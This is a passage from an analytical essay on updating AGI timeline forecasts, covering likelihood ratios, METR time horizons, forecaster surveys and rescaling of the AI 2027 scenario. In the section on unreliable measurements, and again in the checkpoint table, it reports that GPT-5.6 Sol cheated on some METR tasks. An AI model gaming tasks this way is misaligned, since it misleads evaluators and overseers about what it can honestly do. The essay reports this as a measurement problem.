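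Only AI's poor performance at messy work, where goals are unclear and feedback is slow, pointed towards later AGI. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of running a vending machine, AI models finished with about $10,000, while a good human player could probably make over $60,000. Models in the AI Village, where they run real projects, organised an event that 23 people attended. The company Andon Labs put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them. A similar shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of the rent. On AA-Briefcase, a test made up of month-long office projects, the best model fully completed about 3% of tasks.

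Wiblin thought AI had improved from catastrophic failure to "mere failure" at this kind of work. Later tests haven't reversed that assessment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The five-to-one count in favor of earlier AGI depends on how Wiblin grouped his evidence. If he had listed Vending-Bench, the AI Village, Andon Labs' businesses and AA-Briefcase separately, the count would have been five to four. Counting also gives a weak result the same weight as a strong one. Wiblin didn't revise his timeline by counting, but he didn't attach numbers to his items either, so nobody can check how he got from the evidence to a particular year.

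### Adding evidence without counting it twice

Log likelihood ratios give each item a weight. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule in its odds form turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(E_i\mid H)}{P(E_i\mid \text{not }H)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, a likelihood ratio of 2 adds 1, a ratio of one half subtracts 1, and a ratio of 1 adds nothing. Ten items that each have a ratio of 1.05 add about 0.7 in total, less than a single item with a ratio of 2.

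The formula is correct only if the items are conditionally independent, meaning that if we knew whether the hypothesis was true, learning one result wouldn't change how likely we thought the others were. AI indicators often fail this condition. For instance, three coding benchmarks may all rise because a company has trained its model heavily on programming.

Take a forecaster who gives early AGI a 25% chance. She sees good results on three coding indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own, and a poor result on messy work with a ratio of 0.5. The numbers are invented:

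| Indicator | Ratio if independent | Log (base 2) | Ratio given the results above it | Log (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coding indicator | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| Second coding indicator | 2 | +1 | 1.2 | +0.26 |
| Third coding indicator | 2 | +1 | 1.2 | +0.26 |
| Messy work | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | +2 | 1.44 | +0.53 |
| Chance of early AGI, starting from 25% | 57% | | 32% | |

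If she treats the indicators as independent, she more than doubles her probability. If the second and third coding indicators add only 1.2 each, she raises it by seven points.

The ratio of 1.2 for the second indicator takes into account that the first has already risen. On its own, the second indicator might have a 60% chance of rising if AGI is near and a 30% chance if it is far, a ratio of 2. But once the first indicator has risen, those chances might be 90% and 75%. The second rise is then likely whether AGI is near or far, so it does little to distinguish the two cases.

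She should reconsider the messy-work result in the same way. Poor results on messy work should lower her probability more when coding performance has just risen sharply, because they suggest that the two abilities are separate. If this lowers the ratio from 0.5 to 0.4, her final probability is 28%, a net change of three points from all four indicators.

Four of Wiblin's five positive items overlap. Programmers found agents useful because the models had improved at coding, and those programmers' purchases are part of the revenue. Anthropic's staff use the same models for their own code. Wiblin thought much of the rise in Claude's success on hard programming tasks came from the switch to Mythos, which he also counted separately. The finding about AI's costs is the most independent item. A forecaster who added all five at full weight would revise too far.

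A figure that looks new is sometimes an old one in different units. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, which estimates that the best available AI models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd calculated this from Anthropic's capability index. It isn't another measurement of the time horizon, so a forecaster who has already taken the index into account shouldn't revise again because of the chart. For the same reason, agreement among AI Futures Project's three forecasting methods is weaker evidence the more inputs they share.

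Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's report on the company raised this to 1.9, mainly by adding newer models to the same index. thezvi thought that people who revised sharply in response were correcting their failure to revise earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid progress for months. That is mostly right about the data, but a forecaster who suspected the companies of exaggerating had good reason to discount their claims. Outside confirmation lets her remove some of that discount, and she should revise by that amount, which will be much more than the revision of someone who already believed the companies.

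### Milestones that need several abilities

Milestones that need several abilities raise a problem that adding log likelihood ratios doesn't solve. Suppose a milestone requires AI to be good at both coding and messy work. A forecaster thinks coding has a 60% chance of being ready by 2030, and messy work a 30% chance. After a year of excellent coding results and disappointing shops, she changes these to 85% and 25%. Whether the milestone has become more likely depends on how closely she thinks the two abilities are linked:

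| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ready by 2030 | 60% | 85% |
| Messy work ready by 2030 | 30% | 25% |
| Both ready, if the abilities are independent | 18% | 21% |
| Both ready, if they are as dependent as possible | 30% | 25% |

If the abilities are independent, she multiplies the two probabilities and the milestone becomes slightly more likely. If they are as dependent as possible, AI is ready for coding whenever it is ready for messy work. The probability of the milestone is then just the probability that AI is ready for messy work, so the coding results don't change it.

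Writing $C$ for coding and $M$ for messy work, the chance of having both is

$$P(C\text{ and }M)=P(M)\,P(C\mid M)$$

Her $P(M)$ has fallen by a sixth, so $P(C\mid M)$ has to rise by more than a fifth to compensate. If she already thought coding was over 83% likely to be ready in the worlds where messy work was ready, that rise would take the probability above 100%, which is impossible.

The two abilities seem more likely to be strongly linked than independent, because general improvements in AI help with both, and it's hard to imagine an AI that can run a company but can't program. On these numbers, she should probably lengthen her timeline, even though the coding news was much bigger than the messy-work news.

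This assumes that both abilities are necessary. Wiblin thinks nobody knows how broad an AI's skills must be to automate AI research, and that AI might manage with mediocre skills in some parts of the job if it is fast and numerous enough. Greenblatt writes in the Redwood Research post on easily checked tasks that he often made up for his AI agents' poor judgement by having them do a project far more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. If strength in coding can make up for weakness elsewhere, coding news matters even when AI lags at messy work.

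How to weigh the indicators also depends on the milestone. The Automated Coder (AC) needs strong coding ability and perhaps a modest ability to handle messy work. TED-AI needs nearly every cognitive ability, so its date depends on whichever arrives last. The same year's news could reasonably lead a forecaster to move her AC median earlier and her TED-AI median later.

### Unreliable measurements

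A forecaster sees a reported score, which may differ from the ability she wants to know about. Suppose a new model's true time horizon has an 80% chance of exceeding 24 hours if AGI is near, and a 40% chance if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 2, so learning that the true horizon exceeds 24 hours would raise her probability that AGI is near from 25% to 40%. But suppose the test puts a model on the right side of 24 hours only 70% of the time. The chance of a report above 24 hours is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, if AGI is near, and 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 46%, if it is far. The ratio drops to 1.35, so such a report should raise her probability only to 31%, and a test that was right half the time would leave it at 25%.

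METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how large the error can be. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6 would have given about 24 hours by then, so a forecaster could treat the same test as a disappointment or a huge leap.

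There are arguments for both strict and lenient scoring. Strict scoring, which counts cheating as failure, comes closest to measuring what a customer would get. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so strict scoring can understate its ability. A forecaster should decide which question she is asking before seeing the values, or spread her probability across all three. Either way, she should give this result much less weight than a clean measurement.

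The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced some tasks and added others, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Anyone who based a timeline on that trend would have shortened it, even though no AI model had changed.

Long tasks were the scarcest. Of the 228 tasks in the new collection, 31 would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the collection as nearly saturated, meaning the best AI models could do almost all of it. Replacing it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take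 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Once a model can do nearly everything in a test, its score shows only the minimum level of its ability. Such a score is still strong evidence against a slowdown, but it can't help a forecaster distinguish fast progress from very fast progress, because a model slightly above the test's ceiling scores about the same as one far above it. In early 2026, many forecasters most wanted to know which of the two was happening. Lee concluded at the time that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

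The longer tasks in METR's November update should help. Faisal cites a doubling time of 3.6 months from the update, which is close to the earlier estimates, so the ceiling probably wasn't hiding a dramatic change in the trend up to that point.

METR's report on Anthropic has a different weakness, because readers can't see most of the evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic then redacted the most important data, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing it could have helped competitors. An outsider has to treat the report as testimony and compare the chance that METR would report a doubling if there had been one with the chance that it would report one if there hadn't. Critics worry that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation. But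 thezvi says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

METR also warned that the index behind its estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, a limitation that disclosure would not fix.

### Whether checkable progress carries over to messy work

AI companies get much of their progress from reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade automatically. This works well for code with tests and mathematics with proofs, but badly for choosing a business strategy, where the results take months to appear and it may never be clear whether the choice was right. The coding indicators are good evidence about AGI if skill at checkable tasks carries over to messy ones, and otherwise are mostly evidence about coding.

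METR's original tasks differ greatly from most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledged: a computer scores every task, none involves interacting with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

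Some evidence suggests that progress in programming and mathematics carries over only weakly to other skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools, though the test had too little early data to rule one out. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, may be a single model with uneven skills of this kind. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a fault he thought AI models no longer had.

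Greenblatt thinks carry-over is weak because judgement comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. He thinks pretraining improves perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall, and that judgement learned through reinforcement in one field doesn't transfer well to others. He still shortened his timeline, partly because he thought very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up AI research considerably, and faster research could then improve judgement. On this view, progress in coding could make AI capable of messy work sooner, even if coding skills themselves never transfer.

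AI has also improved at messy work in absolute terms. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, the best models beat people about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. However, AI did the later grading, and the tasks were well-defined parts of jobs.

OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work support both sides. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Extending the figures in a straight line gives roughly two doublings, about as fast as METR's trend. But Naam found that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time had grown far more slowly than that trend would imply. Agents' ability to finish long tasks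 occasionally seems to be improving much faster than their reliability on short ones, and a company that wants to replace its staff needs reliability.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate progress if employees now delegate harder work, but overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that suit AI.

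The same data also undermine the division between clean coding tasks and messy tasks of every other kind. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, but 43% for building research infrastructure. Even within software, a strong benchmark score may be a poor guide to performance on engineers' actual work.

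The size of the gap is in dispute too. In April, Greenblatt thought that AI's time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. In November, Naam put it at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, and thought it was growing. Naam used the 80% success level and compared the companies' figures with horizons extrapolated from the ECI rather than measured by METR. His gap would be about 15 times if he compared OpenAI's 16 minutes with the 4 hours METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model.

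For an AGI timeline, how fast the gap between METR's horizon and the workplace horizon grows matters more than how large it is. At 80% success, the workplace horizon has to double a little over nine times to go from 16 minutes to a month of work. If it doubles every four months, as METR's does, it reaches a month in late 2029, and if it doubles every eight months, at the end of 2032. A constant 33-fold gap would delay AI by only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each.

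Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI's effects, and regrets that no existing test can answer it. One obstacle is that progress has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. On Vending-Bench, for example, the models' final balance rose tenfold in a year, from about $1,000 to $10,000. Because they start with $500, their profit rose nineteenfold. But they closed only about 15% of the distance to the $60,000 that a good human player might make. All three descriptions are fair, and a forecaster could use any of them to argue that AI is improving quickly or slowly at messy work.

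Human working time is a better unit because it can apply to both kinds of task. Researchers could draw a random sample of real jobs from a company, including jobs that staff wouldn't normally give to AI, and time people who know the work as they do each one. Experts would then grade the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. Repeating this with the same sample for each new model would show whether the horizon for messy work was doubling as fast as that for checkable work, at both 50% and 80% success.

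That would measure the gap without explaining it, since companies might also be training their models on messy work directly. To test carry-over itself, a company could give a copy of a model extra reinforcement learning on checkable tasks only, then compare it with the original on messy jobs that neither had trained on. A large improvement would justify treating coding progress as evidence about AGI more generally. Wiblin suspects that the companies may already know more from their own experiments, but as far as he could tell in July, none had published the answer.

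## What near-term predictions reveal about long-term timelines

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2035 yet, but many forecasters also predicted what AI would do in 2025 or 2026, and most of those predictions can now be checked. Accuracy on these short-range questions is a reason to trust someone's long-range forecast only if people with short timelines and people with long ones predicted different things. If both groups expected a benchmark score of 80% and the score turns out to be 80%, the result favours neither group.

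In an invented example, a forecaster gives early AGI a 25% chance. People with short timelines thought scores on a coding benchmark had an 85% chance of passing some threshold during the year, and people with long timelines thought the chance was 80%. The scores pass it, and the likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.80, or 1.06, raises her estimate to 26%. The two groups also gave chances of 15% and 5% that AI companies' revenue would more than quadruple. It does, and the likelihood ratio of 3 would on its own raise her estimate from 25% to 50%. The revenue growth is much stronger evidence than the benchmark result, even though both groups thought it was unlikely.

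Forecasting contests often score people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under that rule, the gap between the scores of a short-timeline forecaster $S$ and a long-timeline forecaster $L$ is the log likelihood ratio:

$$\log P_S(E)-\log P_L(E)=\log\frac{P_S(E)}{P_L(E)}$$

A tie therefore means a ratio of 1. The two may have tied because they made the same prediction, in which case no result could have favored either one. Or they may have made different predictions and the result fell between them, so a different result could have favored one of them.

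### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year ahead for AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through its AI newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior: 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. They already took short timelines seriously, with a median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) of 2030, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey of researchers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

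On benchmarks, their median forecasts were mostly good:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
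| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but this was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it scored about 24%. The median of the answers given before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of later answers was around 10% too high. Pooling the two groups cancelled much of the error. The 24% score came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch's tests, which settled the forecast question, put o3 nearer 19%.

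Other results also need careful interpretation. The RE-Bench outcome covers five of the benchmark's seven problems, and OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July. The clear miss was Cybench, where some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish scores suggesting their models could carry out cyberattacks.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both did. The median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that rating rose too. Many had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI dropped its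 persuasion category, so the question about it could not be resolved.

Revenue was the largest surprise. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an old number for OpenAI, and about $6.4 billion would have been closer. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8 times from that figure. Respondents could also give 80% confidence intervals, and 58% of those for revenue contained the outcome, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

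Since the benchmark forecasts were about right, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the world would "naively" seem to be on track for HLMI in 2030. But the accuracy of those forecasts doesn't favor 2030 over later dates, because respondents with earlier and later timelines scored about the same. Those with medians of 2030 or earlier averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those with later medians averaged +0.059, on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

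The groups tied despite making different predictions. People with short timelines tended to forecast higher scores, on FrontierMath for example, so a very high or very low result could have favoured one side. But some people with long timelines don't expect benchmarks to rise slowly. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose AGI median was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think a rising benchmark shows about progress towards HLMI. Two people who disagree about that can both correctly forecast 81% on SWE-bench and keep their timelines.

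A question can separate the two timeline groups only if it measures what they disagree about. Revenue is a candidate, because customers pay for usefulness. The LessWrong writer jessicata, who collects and grades public predictions about AI, records Erdil saying that current revenue growth, if it doesn't slow down, leads to full automation of remote work within ten years. He gave that about a 30% chance. So another year of revenue growing 4.8 times should change his forecast more than any benchmark in the survey. But Epoch compared the groups only on benchmarks, so its comparison can't show which group predicted revenue better.

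Individual rankings are also inconclusive. Cotra came third, and the three AI Futures Project staff named on the leaderboard came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, a good record for people with short timelines. But each of the three did worst on a benchmark where progress was slower than he had predicted. AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, and its questions run to the end of the year. It also covers coding uplift, which should be more informative about automated research.

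### Panels that expected less

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems on which the best models had scored zero without outside tools earlier that year. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

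Four years of expected progress had apparently happened in weeks, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the jump came from very few of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about one time in twenty. The experts' forecasts were still wrong on the question as asked, because the institute will count the result as at least 33% whatever later models do.

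Forecasters also underestimated METR's time horizon. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Its chart now gives the model 4 hours, which is above all three medians.

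The experts' answer is almost exactly what you get by starting at 1.5 hours and doubling every seven months, METR's original estimate of the long-run doubling time. The more recent doubling time of four months would have given about 6.4 hours. Perhaps the respondents used the older trend, or expected a slowdown and arrived at the same number.

All three groups gave similar answers for 2026, so the outcome will give us little reason to believe one over another. They differed much more on a longer-range question. The median superforecaster expected a model to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours is only a little over one doubling beyond what the groups expected for the end of 2026. On METR's recent trend, going from four hours to eight would take about four months, so we should soon learn which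 group was closest.

The eight-hour question also helps interpret the experts' AGI median of 2050. They expected benchmarks to rise slowly, so at least part of their long timeline may rest on a forecast that is failing, and to that extent the timeline should get shorter. Their errors would hardly bear on the 2050 date if they had expected benchmarks to rise quickly but thought that benchmarks mean little.

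Forecasters in an older tournament made the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions and finds that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated language models' scores on three benchmarks.

Public predictions err in the other direction. Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded had overestimated progress. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but the best score she cites is 37.2%. She notes a selection effect, since people who expect something dramatic next year are more likely to announce it. Some forecasters have therefore underestimated progress while others have overestimated it, so no single correction applies to everyone's timeline.

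### Rescaling a written scenario

The AI Futures Project uses near-term predictions more directly. A forecaster writes a detailed scenario with dates, such as *AI 2027*, and later checks whether events are following roughly the same path. If they are, she estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario, then stretches or compresses the remaining dates to match.

Suppose a scenario starting in January 2025 has a benchmark reaching 80% in January 2026 and the Automated Coder (AC) arriving in January 2028. The benchmark actually reaches 80% in April 2026, so 12 months of the scenario have taken 15 months, which is 80% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the remaining 24 months of the scenario will take 30 months, which moves the AC to October 2028.

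The group first graded *AI 2027* on its predictions for 2025, and estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 it raised that estimate to roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. The group calculated that the AC would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

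Both of the group's dates are consistent with the AC arriving around the end of 2026 in the original scenario. Readers who try to reproduce the calculation can easily get a later date if they start from the scenario's "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the AC. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario's publication, and dividing 23 months by 0.75 gives late 2027.

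The overall pace depends heavily on which measures are included. Coding uplift had the slowest relative pace, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. A single overall pace obscures this difference, and uplift is the measure closest to the AC. The scenario's largest error was in its prediction of public concern about AI. The group dropped older predictions for the August grading, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, so some of the rise from 65% may come from grading different questions.

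If the two gradings did measure the same things from April 2025, the recent pace would be well above the average. Nine months at 65% followed by seven months at nearly 90% gives 75% over the whole period. A forecaster would then have to decide whether to extend the average or the recent pace, and the method provides no rule for choosing.

Some predictions can't sensibly be scored as a percentage of the predicted pace, such as 75%. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and the group concluded that this probably hadn't happened. The scenario also placed Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. The group estimated a gap of about four months, which seems close enough.

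Rescaling assumes a constant pace. AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would stretch the later steps more than the earlier ones. METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, which suggests that later steps could instead take less time. A lag in 2025 could also delay the point at which AI starts to accelerate research, and the rest of the scenario might then start later without taking any longer.

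A scenario can also match events for years and still be wrong about what comes next. jessicata quotes the researcher Matthew Barnett, who didn't expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, but did expect *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around then. Someone with his views would expect a good match in 2026 whether or not the scenario is right about later years, so the match has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It is evidence against forecasts that AI would stall in 2025, but not against forecasts that the scenario will go wrong later.

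Cotra declined to rescale her own forecasts. In January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one that year and about a 20% chance for the harder one. By August she judged in *Hurtling through 2026* that AI was reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was far ahead of her predictions, with several systems getting perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Video and logistics were roughly on track. For logistics, AI might have been able to organise a child's birthday party, but she was confident it hadn't organised a wedding for 100 guests.

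She didn't think this should automatically raise her probability of extreme outcomes such as the full automation of AI research. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are unusually easy for AI. Progress that year was also faster than she had forecast but slower than *AI 2027* had forecast. A pace is measured against one written trajectory, so anyone using a different trajectory has to recalculate it.

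### Checkpoints for Anthropic's prediction

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It described this as AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work autonomously for days or weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make the prediction testable before the deadline and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

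He first had to decide what Anthropic's prediction meant. Anthropic used "expect" in some statements and only "could" in others, so he assumed the company meant about a 50% chance. He took powerful AI to include the ability to automate AI R&D almost completely, along with most white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously couldn't do any of this by the start of July 2027, he would count the prediction as false. One commenter on jessicata's collection thought Anthropic meant something more modest, an AI that can do work that takes a Nobel laureate days or weeks but can't make discoveries that take years.

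Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt made some by applying the pace method in reverse. He judged that in October 2025 the world was where *AI 2027* had been in June, 27 months before that scenario reached a comparable level of AI. Reaching that level by March 2027 would mean covering those 27 months in 17, so he compressed the rest of the scenario's timeline to about 60% of its length. His checkpoints use randomly chosen engineering tasks inside an AI company, measured by how long they would take a skilled engineer who is new to the project. To compare them with METR's results, he suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon.

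| Checkpoint | What should happen if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at day-long tasks | Nearly met on task length: half of Opus 4.6's horizon is 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; two-week tasks | Missed on task length, unless cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol counts as success |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; tasks of many months | Missed: half of GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 20 hours |
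| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering | Far off in October, when OpenAI's agents failed most research tasks longer than four hours |

The speed of engineers is harder to check. The fourfold uplift from Anthropic's April survey would exceed the June checkpoint, but Kokotajlo's twofold estimate would not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code shipped compared with 2021 to 2025. That doesn't settle the question, because Greenblatt measures how much faster the engineers would have to work without AI to be as valuable to the company, and eight times as much code could be worth much less than an eightfold speedup. Greenblatt says in the title of an essay Wiblin lists that he would radically shorten his timeline if Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive.

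Even the results on task length depend on how METR's figures are converted into task lengths inside AI companies. Greenblatt forecast that by December AI would typically manage tasks of nearly a day inside these companies. Halving METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra gives about 20 hours, well ahead of his forecast, but OpenAI's figures for its own staff suggest a 50% horizon of less than four hours, which is well behind it. He had warned that the factor of one half was a guess and could change. But AI missed the September checkpoint by a wide margin on either measure, because it required success at tasks of many months.

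Missing the milestone is strong evidence against powerful AI arriving by early 2027, because Greenblatt and someone who believed Anthropic's prediction expected such different results. Suppose a miss had a 10% chance if powerful AI will arrive by then and a 95% chance if it won't. Someone who thought arrival by then was 50% likely should lower that to under 10%, and Greenblatt should go from 6% to under 1%.

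Near-term predictions are much weaker evidence about 2029. In a comment on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* on LessWrong, a reader argued that the time horizon was doubling about every three and a half months, not every seven. Greenblatt replied that he expected a doubling time of about five and a half months, and that his timeline for Anthropic's prediction required less than one month. The commenter's estimate turned out to be closer to the recent trend. The long-run trend Greenblatt cited projected an 80% time horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026, but METR reported a 3-hour horizon in May.

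Greenblatt had also written down how he would revise his timeline. If progress kept up with the checkpoints through June, he would move his median for full automation of AI R&D to around mid-2029 and give it perhaps a 20% chance of arriving before May 2027. If progress matched his own expectations, he would lengthen his timeline slightly. If it was faster than he expected but slower than the checkpoints, he would shorten his timeline, while Anthropic should probably lengthen its own. METR's measurements matched this last case, and Greenblatt had already shortened his timeline in April.

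## Waiting, reversals and revisions that can be foreseen

Greenblatt's written plan covered results that would shorten his timeline and results that would lengthen it. If the revisions in such a plan would, on average, raise a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030, she already has grounds for a higher probability today. Her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, which is the no-drift rule, or what mathematicians call the martingale property. A forecaster can obey this rule and still know which way she will probably revise next, move her median back every year, or reverse herself within months.

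### The no-drift rule

The rule follows from the law of total probability. Let $A$ be the arrival of AGI by the end of 2028, and let $E$ be a strong result on a test that is due next month:

$$P(A)=P(A\mid E)\,P(E)+P(A\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E)$$

The left side is the forecaster's probability today. The right side contains the two probabilities she might hold next month, each multiplied by her chance of ending up with it.

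The invented forecaster who gives $A$ a 25% chance thinks a strong result is 37.5% likely and would raise her estimate to 40%. She thinks a weak result is 62.5% likely and would lower it to 16%. Her expected estimate after the result is 0.375 × 40% + 0.625 × 16% = 25%, the same as her current estimate. She will probably lower her estimate, because a weak result is more likely, but only by nine points, compared with a rise of fifteen points after a strong result.

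The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2030. It doesn't apply to "AGI within ten years", which is a different event each time she answers because the ten years start later. The rule also applies to her mean arrival date, if the mean is finite, but not to her median, which is what most people publish.

Suppose a forecaster will learn next year whether present methods are enough for AGI. She thinks there is a 60% chance that they are, in which case AGI will arrive in 2030, and that otherwise it will arrive in 2045. Her median is 2030 today, and next year it will be either 2030 or 2045, with an expected value of 2036. Her median can therefore only stay the same or move later, even though she has made no mistake. Her mean is 2036 today, and its expected value next year is also 2036.

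### Knowing which way the next revision will go

Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch charted other people's timelines and noticed that everyone who revised theirs between January and April 2026 had moved them earlier. In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (FutureSearch, 2026), he wrote that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise, but that he felt he knew which way he would revise next. He thought it useful to treat such a feeling as a reason to revise immediately.

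Bayesians can often predict the direction of their next update, as Carlsmith (2023) explained in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result in the newspaper, should be 99% sure that they will soon be more confident. They have a 99% chance of gaining one percentage point and a 1% chance of losing 99, so the expected change is zero.

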